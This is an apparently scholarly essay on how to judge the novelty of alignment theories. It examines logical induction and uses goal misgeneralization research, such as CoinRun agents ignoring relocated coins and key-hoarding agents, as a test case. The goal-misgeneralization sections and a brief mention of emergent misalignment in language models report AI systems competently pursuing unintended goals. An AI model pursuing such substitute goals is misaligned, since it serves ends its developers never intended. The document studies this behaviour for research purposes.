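A theory can contain new theorems and constructions that answer no question anyone had, so the reviewer also asks whether it solves problems that the earlier theory left open. The philosopher Larry Laudan made problem-solving the measure of scientific progress in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). The commentary *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* summarizes his view that science aims to solve empirical and conceptual problems, and that a theory's merit depends on how many it solves and how important they are. Laudan also counted the problems a theory creates against it. Critics objected that a false theory can do well by this standard, but this objection matters less in mathematics, where solutions come with proofs.

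Solved problems fall into three kinds:

- The old theory could state the problem but not solve it. Mathematicians of the 1600s could state Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. They lacked the theory of elliptic curves that led to a proof in the 1990s.
- The old theory could not state the problem. For statistical mechanics, Shannon's question about how fast someone can send messages over a noisy line was a problem of this kind.
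- The problem exists only because of the new vocabulary. Once Tai had published "Tai's Model", people could ask whether it agreed with the trapezoidal rule, but nobody had needed to know that before.

Only the first two kinds count as progress. By Laudan's accounting, someone who creates a problem and then solves it has made no net progress. To tell the second kind from the third, the reviewer looks for people who wanted an answer before the new theory existed, even if they could only describe the problem in ordinary words. Telegraph engineers, for example, struggled with noisy lines long before Shannon.

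### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

A person without time to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the probability that it is must be zero. Either way, the reasoner must already know the answer, a requirement known as logical omniscience.

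*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back to I. J. Good in 1950, so the problem predates the paper's vocabulary. Relative to standard probability theory, the problem is of the second kind, because that theory doesn't allow a 10% chance that a particular digit of π is a 7. But several authors had already relaxed the theory to allow such beliefs, and their versions are closer rivals to logical induction than the standard theory is.

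In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined coherence for probabilities assigned to all the sentences of a logical language. Theorems get probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add up. He also wanted a reasoner to approach certainty about a general claim as it checked every instance. These conditions describe what someone would believe after thinking forever, but not what they should believe before then.

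Even the end state can be impossible to compute. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a version that Gaifman and Snir published in 1982, which gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define these probabilities, then a formula could also define arithmetical truth as having probability 1, which Tarski proved impossible. Formulas of arithmetic can define anything a program can calculate, so no program can calculate these probabilities.

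Ian Hacking's 1967 attempt started from the classic argument that anyone who breaks the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. With mathematical facts, a bookmaker can arrange such bets just by knowing a fact that the bettor doesn't, as Ellery Eells later noted. Hacking therefore weakened the laws, so that B has to be at least as probable as A only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This left open what the reasoner should believe while they suspect the implication but haven't proved it.

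In 1983, Daniel Garber tried to solve a puzzle about old evidence. Astronomers had long known of a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain, and it became strong evidence for general relativity. But if the evidence E is already certain, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of a theory T unchanged. Garber suggested that scientists had learned a logical fact, that T implies E, and he gave this fact its own probability. For example, if "T implies E" has probability 0.3, T has probability 0.2, and both together have probability 0.12, then learning the implication raises the probability of T to 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. If both together had probability 0.03, the probability of T would fall to 0.03/0.3 = 0.1. Garber's framework allows either result and does not determine which is reasonable.

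### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues also weakened the Dutch book argument, but by limiting the bookmaker. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

- Proofs arrive over time. By day n, a theorem prover has produced a finite list of theorems, such as all those that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves in at most n characters.
- Every sentence has a price between $0 and $1 each day. A share in the sentence is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false.
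- A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares each day in response to the prices. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

"Logical Induction" values a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world assigns "true" or "false" to each sentence in a way that respects words such as "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

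Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, the proof appears on day 20, and a trader buys one share a day. By day 19, the trader has paid $9.50 for shares that could still be worthless in some plausible world. From day 20, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $10 ahead that day and $500 ahead on day 1,000. Its losses never exceed $9.50 while its gains grow without limit, so these prices violate the criterion.

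A trader can also profit from bets that never settle. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B. Ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each cost $5 in total. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues first show how to stop a single trader from profiting when they know its strategy for the day. They require the trader's orders to change continuously with prices. They then adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy or subtracting the number it would sell, keeping the price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, for each sentence, the trader either doesn't trade it, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, none of which can make a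 profit. For example, if a trader orders 2 × (0.7 − p) shares at a price of p, it orders nothing at 70 cents, so that is the fixed point. If a trader would buy a share at any price, the fixed point is $1.

Continuity is necessary because sentences can refer to their own prices. One example is "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise will trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. Over a series of such sentences, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can reliably identify which side of 50 cents they are on.

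A program can find approximate fixed points by trial and error, close enough that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so less than $1 in total. To block all the efficient traders, the algorithm combines them into one, adding the nth trader on its list on day n. It runs copies of the kth trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and weights the trades of the copy with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b). Even if every other copy lost its whole budget, the weighted losses would total at most $2. So if any trader could make unlimited gains, the combination could too, but the prices keep the combination's total gain below $1.

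### Borrowed machinery and new results

Much of this machinery predates logical induction. Statisticians had already studied whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning, for example, that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Earlier work on prediction with expert advice had produced algorithms that combine many forecasters and give more weight to those that have done well. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their market closely resembles a learning algorithm that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock built from betting markets in 2012.

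The closest match to the fixed-point step is in Shafer and Vovk's game-theoretic probability, which tests forecasts by whether a gambler with limited capital can get rich betting against them. In 2005 Vovk, Takemura and Shafer showed that a forecaster of yes-or-no events can always choose probabilities that keep the gambler from gaining, as long as the betting strategy is continuous. A critic can therefore fairly say that the step that blocks a single trader is an old idea.

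In those settings, however, the forecaster usually learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A mathematical claim may take billions of days to settle, or never settle. Logical induction can still score traders by valuing their shares in every world not yet ruled out, which rewards them for noticing logical relations between sentences. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already had coherence in the limit. The main addition is that a logical inductor's prices can become accurate before the relevant proofs are found.

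To see why, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. Running the program on any particular input still gives a PA proof for that input, though the run for input n might not finish until day 2ⁿ. A trader can wait for a day n when the claim about input n costs less than 95 cents, buy one share, hold it until the run finishes, and then start again. The trader never risks more than $1 and gains at least 5 cents each time, so a logical inductor can let this happen only finitely often. After some day, the inductor must therefore price the claim about input n at 95 cents or more on day n. If day 50 is late enough, it could do this for input 50 more than a quadrillion days before the run finishes. The same argument works for any price below $1 and any series of theorems that an efficient algorithm can list.

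A similar argument covers the bet on π. For a sequence of digits too far out for traders to calculate in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents if no efficient strategy can pick out a subset in which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that a good reasoner of this kind might have. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and then proved that it has ten others. They trace nine of those ten to authors writing before 2000, including Good, Gaifman, Savage and Hacking, so they did not invent these problems in order to solve them. The tenth is that every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list should get a probability above zero. They know of no formal statement of it before Demski's in 2012, although they think earlier authors had assumed it.

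### What remains unsolved

Whether a logical inductor remains one after someone changes its prices on finitely many days is clearly a question of the third kind. It does, but this reveals a weakness in the theory and doesn't count in its favor. The criterion doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day, so a logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for the first billion days.

It would help to have a deadline by which the price of any given provable sentence must come within a chosen distance of $1, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate one. If a program could, a second program could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable in PA, which no program can do. The second program would run two searches at once. One looks for a proof, and succeeds if the sentence is provable. The other looks for a distance and a day past the deadline for that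 distance on which the price is still too low. It succeeds if the sentence is unprovable, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence always settles below $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal", and it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and possible prices. The algorithm also cannot select which questions to work on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires.

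Logical induction has a mixed record when measured against its precursors. It answers Hacking's open question about what to believe before finding a proof, but only in the long run. It gives up Gaifman's requirement about general claims, which no computable method can combine with coherence in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well their theory handles Garber's puzzle about old evidence.

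### Successors

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, address this gap with an agent that repeatedly chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. Competing hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
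- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing its advice. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

One example is a choice between two options. The first pays ½. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew which option it would choose would prefer the other one. Standard decision theory can express this problem but therefore gives no consistent advice about it.

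The new criterion requires the agent to choose the first option almost all the time. The hypothesis "choose the first option and expect ½" is always right, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least ½. Since it can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn ½ on average, which it can't do if it often chooses anything else. As with logical induction, the guarantee holds only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider only agents that maximize the reward from the present choice and ignore later ones. They argue that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on an open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture.

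More recent work addresses related questions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a fixed-point argument to show that there is an oracle whose answers match the predictions of a reasoner that consults it. Mercier and colleagues looked for a weaker version of Gaifman's probabilities, based on what is provable instead of what is true. A formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, but a program still can't compute them. The same is true of a logical inductor's limiting prices, although a program can compute its prices for any given day.

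*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, connects logical induction to programs that read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, either finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate or does not. A logical inductor's price for the sentence "the opponent cooperates" would give a program a degree of confidence while it was still searching for a proof.

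## Checking for new predictions, tested on goal misgeneralization

Defenders of logical induction can point to proofs, but other alignment concepts describe how trained AI systems behave, so a reviewer has to judge them by their predictions. A concept adds predictions only if it leads people to expect something that the closest earlier theory did not, so naming a failure after it has happened is not enough. This test resembles incremental validity, the standard that a new questionnaire must improve on the predictions made with existing ones.

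### What makes a prediction novel

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, judged series of theories rather than individual theories. A series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some fact that nobody would have expected from its predecessor. It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions turn out to be true. A series that fails either condition is degenerating. When theorists deal with a counterexample only by changing what their words mean, Lakatos calls the result a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", which is close to relabeling.

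Halley's comet is one of Lakatos's main examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. Halley observed part of the comet's path, calculated the rest from Newton's mechanics, and predicted when and where it would return. Earlier astronomers might have noticed that a comet returned at regular intervals, but they could not have predicted it so exactly. Someone who sees a white swan and announces that all swans are white can only go on to find more white swans, which Lakatos did not count as progress.

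If a fact can support a theory only if it was unknown when the theory appeared, its value as evidence depends on when it happened to be discovered. By that rule, the long-known shift in Mercury's orbit could not support Einstein's general relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) covers the attempts to fix this. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the theory was meant to solve. But he used Mercury's orbit as an example because, he said, Einstein had not used it to build his theory. Gardner later pointed out that these are different criteria, since a theorist can hope to explain a fact without using it to build the theory.

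John Worrall developed the second criterion by asking whether anyone would have needed the fact to build the theory. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. If physicists work out the wavelength from the light and dark fringes in one experiment, those fringes do not independently support the wave theory itself. The theory does gain support if the same wavelength then yields the right pattern in a different experiment. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

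A relabeled theory can pass Worrall's test because it inherits the successes of the theory it renames. For example, "Tai's Model" gives the right area for glucose curves that Tai never saw. The reviewer therefore also needs the condition Musgrave proposed in 1974, that the predicted fact must not follow from the best available rival theory. Keynes's objection that the special value of prediction is "altogether imaginary" concerns how strongly a prediction supports a theory, not whether an earlier theory could have made the same prediction.

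To apply these conditions to a concept that redescribes known failures, the reviewer lists the failures the concept was based on and chooses a case outside that list. The reviewer then writes down what the concept and its closest rival each imply about the case, using only what their proponents had published before the result.

### Goal misgeneralization and its rivals

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that do well in training but earn little reward in a new setting, where they still act capably but appear to pursue a different goal. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization and contrasts it with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

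Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ, the series of situations it passes through and actions it takes. One averages over goals R that the agent might be pursuing, and the other averages over fixed rules d that link observations to actions without any goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d),

where η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low but, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). Langosco and colleagues checked this on paths that they generated themselves in a small grid. Paths that led straight to the goal's old position had a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, it was 0.07.

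The calculation is impractical for large environments, so researchers usually infer the goal by watching the agent. But an observer can find some goal to fit almost any competent failure, so the concept makes a testable prediction only if someone names the mistaken goal, or at least the conditions that produce one, before the test.

Goal misgeneralization has three main rival concepts. The most general is distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differ from its training data.

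*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that work on data like the training data but fail elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network correctly sorted new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned the shapes' locations. They concluded that such networks do generalize, but not "in the intended direction". This conclusion is already close to the distinction between capabilities and goals.

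D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They found that models trained identically except for arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets their starting point, could behave very differently in new conditions. They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use a misleading feature. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. If structural conflict were the only problem, models that differed only in these arbitrary choices should share the same defects.

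| Theory | What to expect in a new setting | What to expect if only the random seed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Performance may fall | No forecast |
| Shortcut learning | The system follows an easier feature that matched the right answer in training | No firm forecast |
| Underspecification | Performance may fall, by an amount that training results do not reveal | Behavior differs |
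| Goal misgeneralization | The system competently pursues a substitute goal that earned rewards in training | No firm forecast |

The dates complicate the comparison, but an earlier rival of this kind exists whichever date the reviewer chooses. An early version of Langosco and colleagues' paper used the term "objective robustness failure", and Hubinger and colleagues had distinguished failures of goals from failures of capability in 2019, a year before the papers on shortcuts and underspecification. But Geirhos and colleagues present shortcut learning as a unified account of much older ideas, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language).

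### The CoinRun experiment

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, so an agent earned the same reward whether it was trying to get the coin or to reach the end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

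Across several random seeds, the agents still got past the obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ignored the coin. Because an agent can hit the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agents touched the real coin more often than this estimate, so they may not have ignored it entirely. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with the same amount of training, suggests that a trained agent may also do slightly better just because it has learned to avoid monsters and lava.

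Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. In another replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed the training coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. It needed more variation than the coin agents, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

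### Whether the earlier theories would have forecast it

Distribution shift alone would not have predicted the CoinRun result. It gives a reason to worry that the agent will get less reward when the coin moves, but that could happen because the agent gets stuck, dies or runs past the coin, and distribution shift doesn't favor any one of these.

Shortcut learning comes much closer to predicting the main result. The experiment with stars and moons suggests that an agent that always finds the coin in one place may learn the place instead of the coin. Geirhos and colleagues also noted that varying the colors, sizes and lighting in a simulation helps robots cope with the real world, and that changing the training data can block particular shortcuts. Their theory therefore implies that moving the coin during training should help, though not that moving it in 2% of levels would be enough. Langosco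 and colleagues cite their work when explaining why agents tend to learn simpler substitutes for the intended goal. The main result nearly follows from shortcut learning once the terms are translated.

The translation has some gaps. Geirhos and colleagues thought that convolutional networks, a standard type for processing images, would be less able to use location. The CoinRun and maze agents had convolutional layers, but they learned to head in a fixed direction or to a fixed place. Geirhos and colleagues' game-playing example was also a different kind of failure from the one in CoinRun. A program learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose, which scored well because the reward was badly designed, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly under a correct reward.

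Underspecification explains why the failure was possible, since the training levels gave no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. But its most distinctive prediction, that retrained agents will diverge, did not hold for the agents' broad behavior. There was no structural conflict either, because an agent that looked for the coin would have earned just as much reward in training. The learning method appears to have produced the same goal each time.

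Goal misgeneralization adds the claim that the agent uses its skills to pursue something like a goal. Langosco and colleagues examined this by letting the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. Their agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall. This counts against the idea that reaching the wall was the agent's goal, and shows that the two parts had learned different things.

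A critic of the concept could reply that "keep going right and avoid obstacles" is a simple rule, so there is no need to mention goals. Geirhos and colleagues likewise advise researchers never to credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its behavior.

Goal misgeneralization has a better claim to novelty in a game of keys and chests, which Matthew Barnett proposed in the 2019 post "A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment". The agent needs keys to open chests but is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless. Barnett proposed the test because he was thinking about misaligned goals, although one can describe the result afterwards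 as a shortcut.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures agents' capabilities separately from their goals. It checks whether agents that score badly on the intended goal still do well in levels where the intended and substitute goals require the same behavior, and whether they score well on the substitute goal where the two conflict. In a version of the keys game with at most three reachable chests, an agent that carries more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority. The results suggested that the agents had kept enough skill to pursue the substitute goal. Goal misgeneralization predicts this pattern, whereas distribution shift is equally compatible with agents becoming incompetent.

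The separation is less clear for agents that set their own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that judging whether a target is worth pursuing requires knowing whether and how the agent can reach it. A mistake in that judgment is a failure of capability, but it leads the agent to choose the wrong goal.

### Forecasting goals from an agent's training

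Neither shortcut learning nor the general concept of goal misgeneralization predicts which substitute goal an agent will learn. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, following color over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained convolutional agents in mazes but found the opposite tendency.

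Brown and Young set out to predict such preferences. They trained agents to find one object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies to find a second. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs from 24 objects, with 100 attempts per pair. Their first question was whether each agent's choices were consistent enough to fit a single score for each object, with

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A))).

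Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This measures how consistent the preferences were, not how well they could be predicted from training. The consistency supports describing the agents as having goals, since nothing in the training required it. But it does not show that the agents planned, because an agent that just added up its reactions to color and shape would also be consistent.

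Brown and Young's forecasting model works in much this way. It gives each color and shape a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. For a simplified example, suppose that this level is 4, all values start at 0, and color and shape learn at the same speed:

| | Red | Black | Cross |
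|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After further training on black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After training on black crosses only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A black cross is already worth 2 when the second stage starts, so black and cross gain only 1 each. The agent still values red, it values crosses more than before, and it values black less than if it had never seen a red cross. If the agent must now choose between a red ring and a black ring, the model predicts it will go for the red one in about 73% of the attempts in which it reaches either, although its latest training rewarded black. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their agents. Their full model also lets features learn at different speeds and affect each other.

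Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 adjustable numbers to agents trained in one stage, and the model then correctly predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. This is a novel prediction by Worrall's standard, because setting those numbers did not require the two-stage results, but not by Zahar's original definition, because Brown and Young designed the model to explain effects they had already seen in two-stage agents. A prediction about a new kind of agent would be more convincing. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, and a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well.

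The idea of goal misgeneralization led Brown and Young to ask the question, but it did not predict that old values would inhibit new ones. Research on animals had a closer precedent, which Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light means food, it sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal means food. Brown and Young say that models of this kind of learning inspired theirs.

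### Language models

The evidence on language models is less clear. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in grid worlds, with the task stated in the prompt. The agent succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. But objects that looked like goals also influenced it systematically when they were useless. The researchers designed the test to look for such an influence but explained it only after seeing the results. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress this association in favor of the task.

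Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization both describe this result, but neither predicted it in detail. To make a real prediction, someone would have to specify in advance which useless objects will distract the agent, for example a key but not an equally prominent stone.

Brown and Young also cite papers from 2025 and 2026 on language models that behaved unexpectedly after further training, including work on "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task makes a model broadly misaligned. They think this research shows what can go wrong, but that researchers don't yet understand how it happens well enough to predict it. They hope their approach will eventually help, but so far they have tested it only on small agents in mazes.

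## Reaching a verdict, and the mistakes critics and defenders make

A reviewer can combine the test results better by filling in a record sheet for each claim than by adding up points, because one important theorem can outweigh many borrowed definitions. Some tests also don't apply to some claims. For example, a theorem makes no predictions about experiments, and that doesn't count against it. Here are the sheets for two claims of infra-Bayesianism, side by side.

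| | Updating preserves earlier plans | Regret stays limited even with infinitely many arms |
|---|---|---|
| Closest earlier theory | Gilboa and Schmeidler's update rule, 1993 | Bandit theory, as of 2024 |
| Translation | Read each set of measures with constants as a preference | Let an adversary pick each outcome's distribution from a set |
| What the translation loses | Constants that the agent can update again | Nothing |
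| New theorems | None, only a corollary by translation | Yes, because the known proof fails |
| New constructions | None | A learner, but no efficient way to compute its choices |
| Newly solved problems | None, because the 1993 rule also keeps to the plan | Learning from hypotheses that describe the world only in part |
| New predictions | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Verdict | Reformulation | Extension |

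A single verdict on infra-Bayesianism would have to combine the verdicts on its update rule and its regret bounds. A critic thinking of the update rule and a defender thinking of the regret bounds could then keep arguing without disagreeing about any particular claim.

The verdicts form a scale, with one further option for claims that nobody can judge yet.

| Verdict | When to give it | Example |
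|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | The older theory could state the claim and had already delivered it | Tai's rule |
| Reformulation | The content is the same, but the reviewer can name a question that is now easier to ask or answer | Constants in infra-Bayesian updating |
| Minor extension | The result is new, but standard methods yield it quickly once someone asks the question | An agent never controls what it observes |
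| Extension | The result is new, and standard methods would not have produced it with little work | FairBot |
| Undecided | The claim is still vague, or nobody has checked the closest rival | Some claims about superposition in neural networks |

One new theorem, construction, solved problem or prediction is enough to count as an extension. If the sheet contains none, the claim is a relabeling unless its defenders can name a question that it makes easier to answer.

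The scale in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) measures resemblance instead. It runs from 1, for a completely original research proposal, to 5, for a proposal whose method corresponds step by step to one or two earlier papers. A proposal could score 5 even if it included a proof of something new about the old method.

### Mistakes that critics make

A critic who says that a theory "is just an X" has usually found a formalism that can express it. How informative this is depends on what else the formalism can express. Suppose a reader starts out considering 1,024 possible theories equally likely, so that identifying the right one takes 10 bits. If formalism X can express only 8 of them, learning that the theory is an X provides log₂(1,024/8) = 7 of those bits. If X can express all 1,024, learning this provides no information, and all 10 bits have to come from the specific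 way the theory is translated into X.

Expected utility is a formalism of the second kind. Any policy maximizes the expected value of some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 to every other history. A thermostat is therefore an expected-utility maximizer. But if the policy covers 1,000 situations, this utility function has to specify the prescribed action in all 1,000, so it is a copy of the policy. The translation from Cartesian frames to Chu spaces, by contrast, consists of three changes of name that work for every frame.

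A critic who claims that a new theory only renames an older one should write out the translation into the older formalism. If the translation has to restate most of the new theory's content, the older formalism did not already have that content. Even if the translation is short, the reviewer still has to check whether the new theory produces new results.

Critics also credit the older theory with results it acquired later, which is why the reviewer sets a cutoff date for the older theory. A textbook on Chu spaces written today could include Garrabrant's theorem about control and observation, and a critic who learned it there might assume it had always been part of the subject. Gupta and Pruthi avoided this mistake by telling their experts to consider only papers available by April 2024, the training data cutoff of the language model that generated most of the proposals.

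A third mistake is to assume that a result with an easy proof adds nothing. In *Novelty in Science*, a guide for peer reviewers, Black (2022) complains that reviewers regularly mistake complexity, difficulty and technicality for novelty. *About Novelty* (2022), a set of notes on the guide, gives the example of a reviewer who objects that a paper changes only one term in a formula and otherwise follows earlier work. An idea seems obvious once someone has explained it, so the notes advise reviewers to judge it from the standpoint of people who had not yet heard it. They add that a simple idea can be either important or trivial.

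One way to tell an extension from a renaming is to ask specialists to guess the result before they see the proof, as Critch did for programs like FairBot. That proof is short, but none of the people he asked had found it.

### Mistakes that defenders make

Defenders sometimes mistake new terms for new ideas. Someone who calls the longest side of a right-angled triangle the "span" could define the half-span, the span ratio and the span circle, and prove a theorem about each. To find out how much of this is new, the reviewer replaces every new term with its definition. If the half-span theorem is that the squares of the two shorter sides add up to four times the square of the half-span, replacing "half-span" with "half the longest side" gives Pythagoras's theorem.

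Defenders also compare their theory with a weak rival, often because they searched in good faith and missed the strong one. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (2025) tested how well software could find the original paper behind an idea that a language model had rewritten. When the model had only rephrased an idea about language processing, a standard search tool listed the original among its top five results 98% of the time. When the model had turned the idea into an incremental variation, the tool did so only 34% of the time, and special training raised this only to 41%. An older theory written in another field's vocabulary is likely to be even harder to find.

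The result of a search also depends on what the searcher expects. In a study by Si and colleagues, experts judged research proposals by language models to be more novel than proposals by people. Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents, including four that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts found that 24% of the documents, including two of the four published examples, copied earlier work or borrowed heavily from it, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed this.

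Gupta and Pruthi's result shows that experts who look for a source can find one that others missed, so defenders should spend some time trying to prove that their own theory is old. The result doesn't show that people are more original than language models, because Gupta and Pruthi didn't check human proposals in the same way.

Other defenders concede that the formalism and the theorems are old, but say that the real contribution is the "agentic perspective" behind them, which nobody has defined. Without a definition, nobody can translate it into the older theory's terms, so neither critics nor defenders can show whether it is new. The verdict should be "undecided" until someone describes a case in which the new perspective and the older theory give different answers.

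### Whether early translation harms new ideas

A defender might reply that an idea needs time to develop before anyone translates it. Ngo (2026) makes this argument about machine learning (ML) in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. A field's ontology here is the set of concepts it uses to describe its subject. ML researchers used to specify an agent's goal through its reward function, so even the idea of instructing an AI in ordinary language did not fit their ontology. Situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, did not fit either. Ngo says that ML researchers later adopted both ideas because the alignment ontology described language models better.

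In the meantime, Ngo argues, alignment researchers wasted time and sometimes confused themselves by adapting their concepts to suit ML researchers. One of his examples is "goal misgeneralization", which implies that the agent has missed the correct way to generalize. He thinks "correct generalization" is not well defined. He is less sure about "out-of-context reasoning", because putting it in ML terms seems to have helped Owain Evans and others do interesting experiments. Ngo concludes that researchers should have protected alignment ideas from premature exposure to ML thinking, but he concedes that pressure from ML researchers can make alignment work more precise and tie it more closely to earlier literature.

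A reviewer mostly asks for precision and grounding in the literature. The translations Ngo regrets went in one direction and left out whatever ML could not express. A reviewer translates in both directions and records what is lost, so the record sheet would list the question of whether a correct generalization exists as missing from the ML version. Ngo's evidence is also one-sided. He describes good ideas that ML researchers resisted, but judging whether early exposure does more harm than good would also require counting the bad ideas it stopped.

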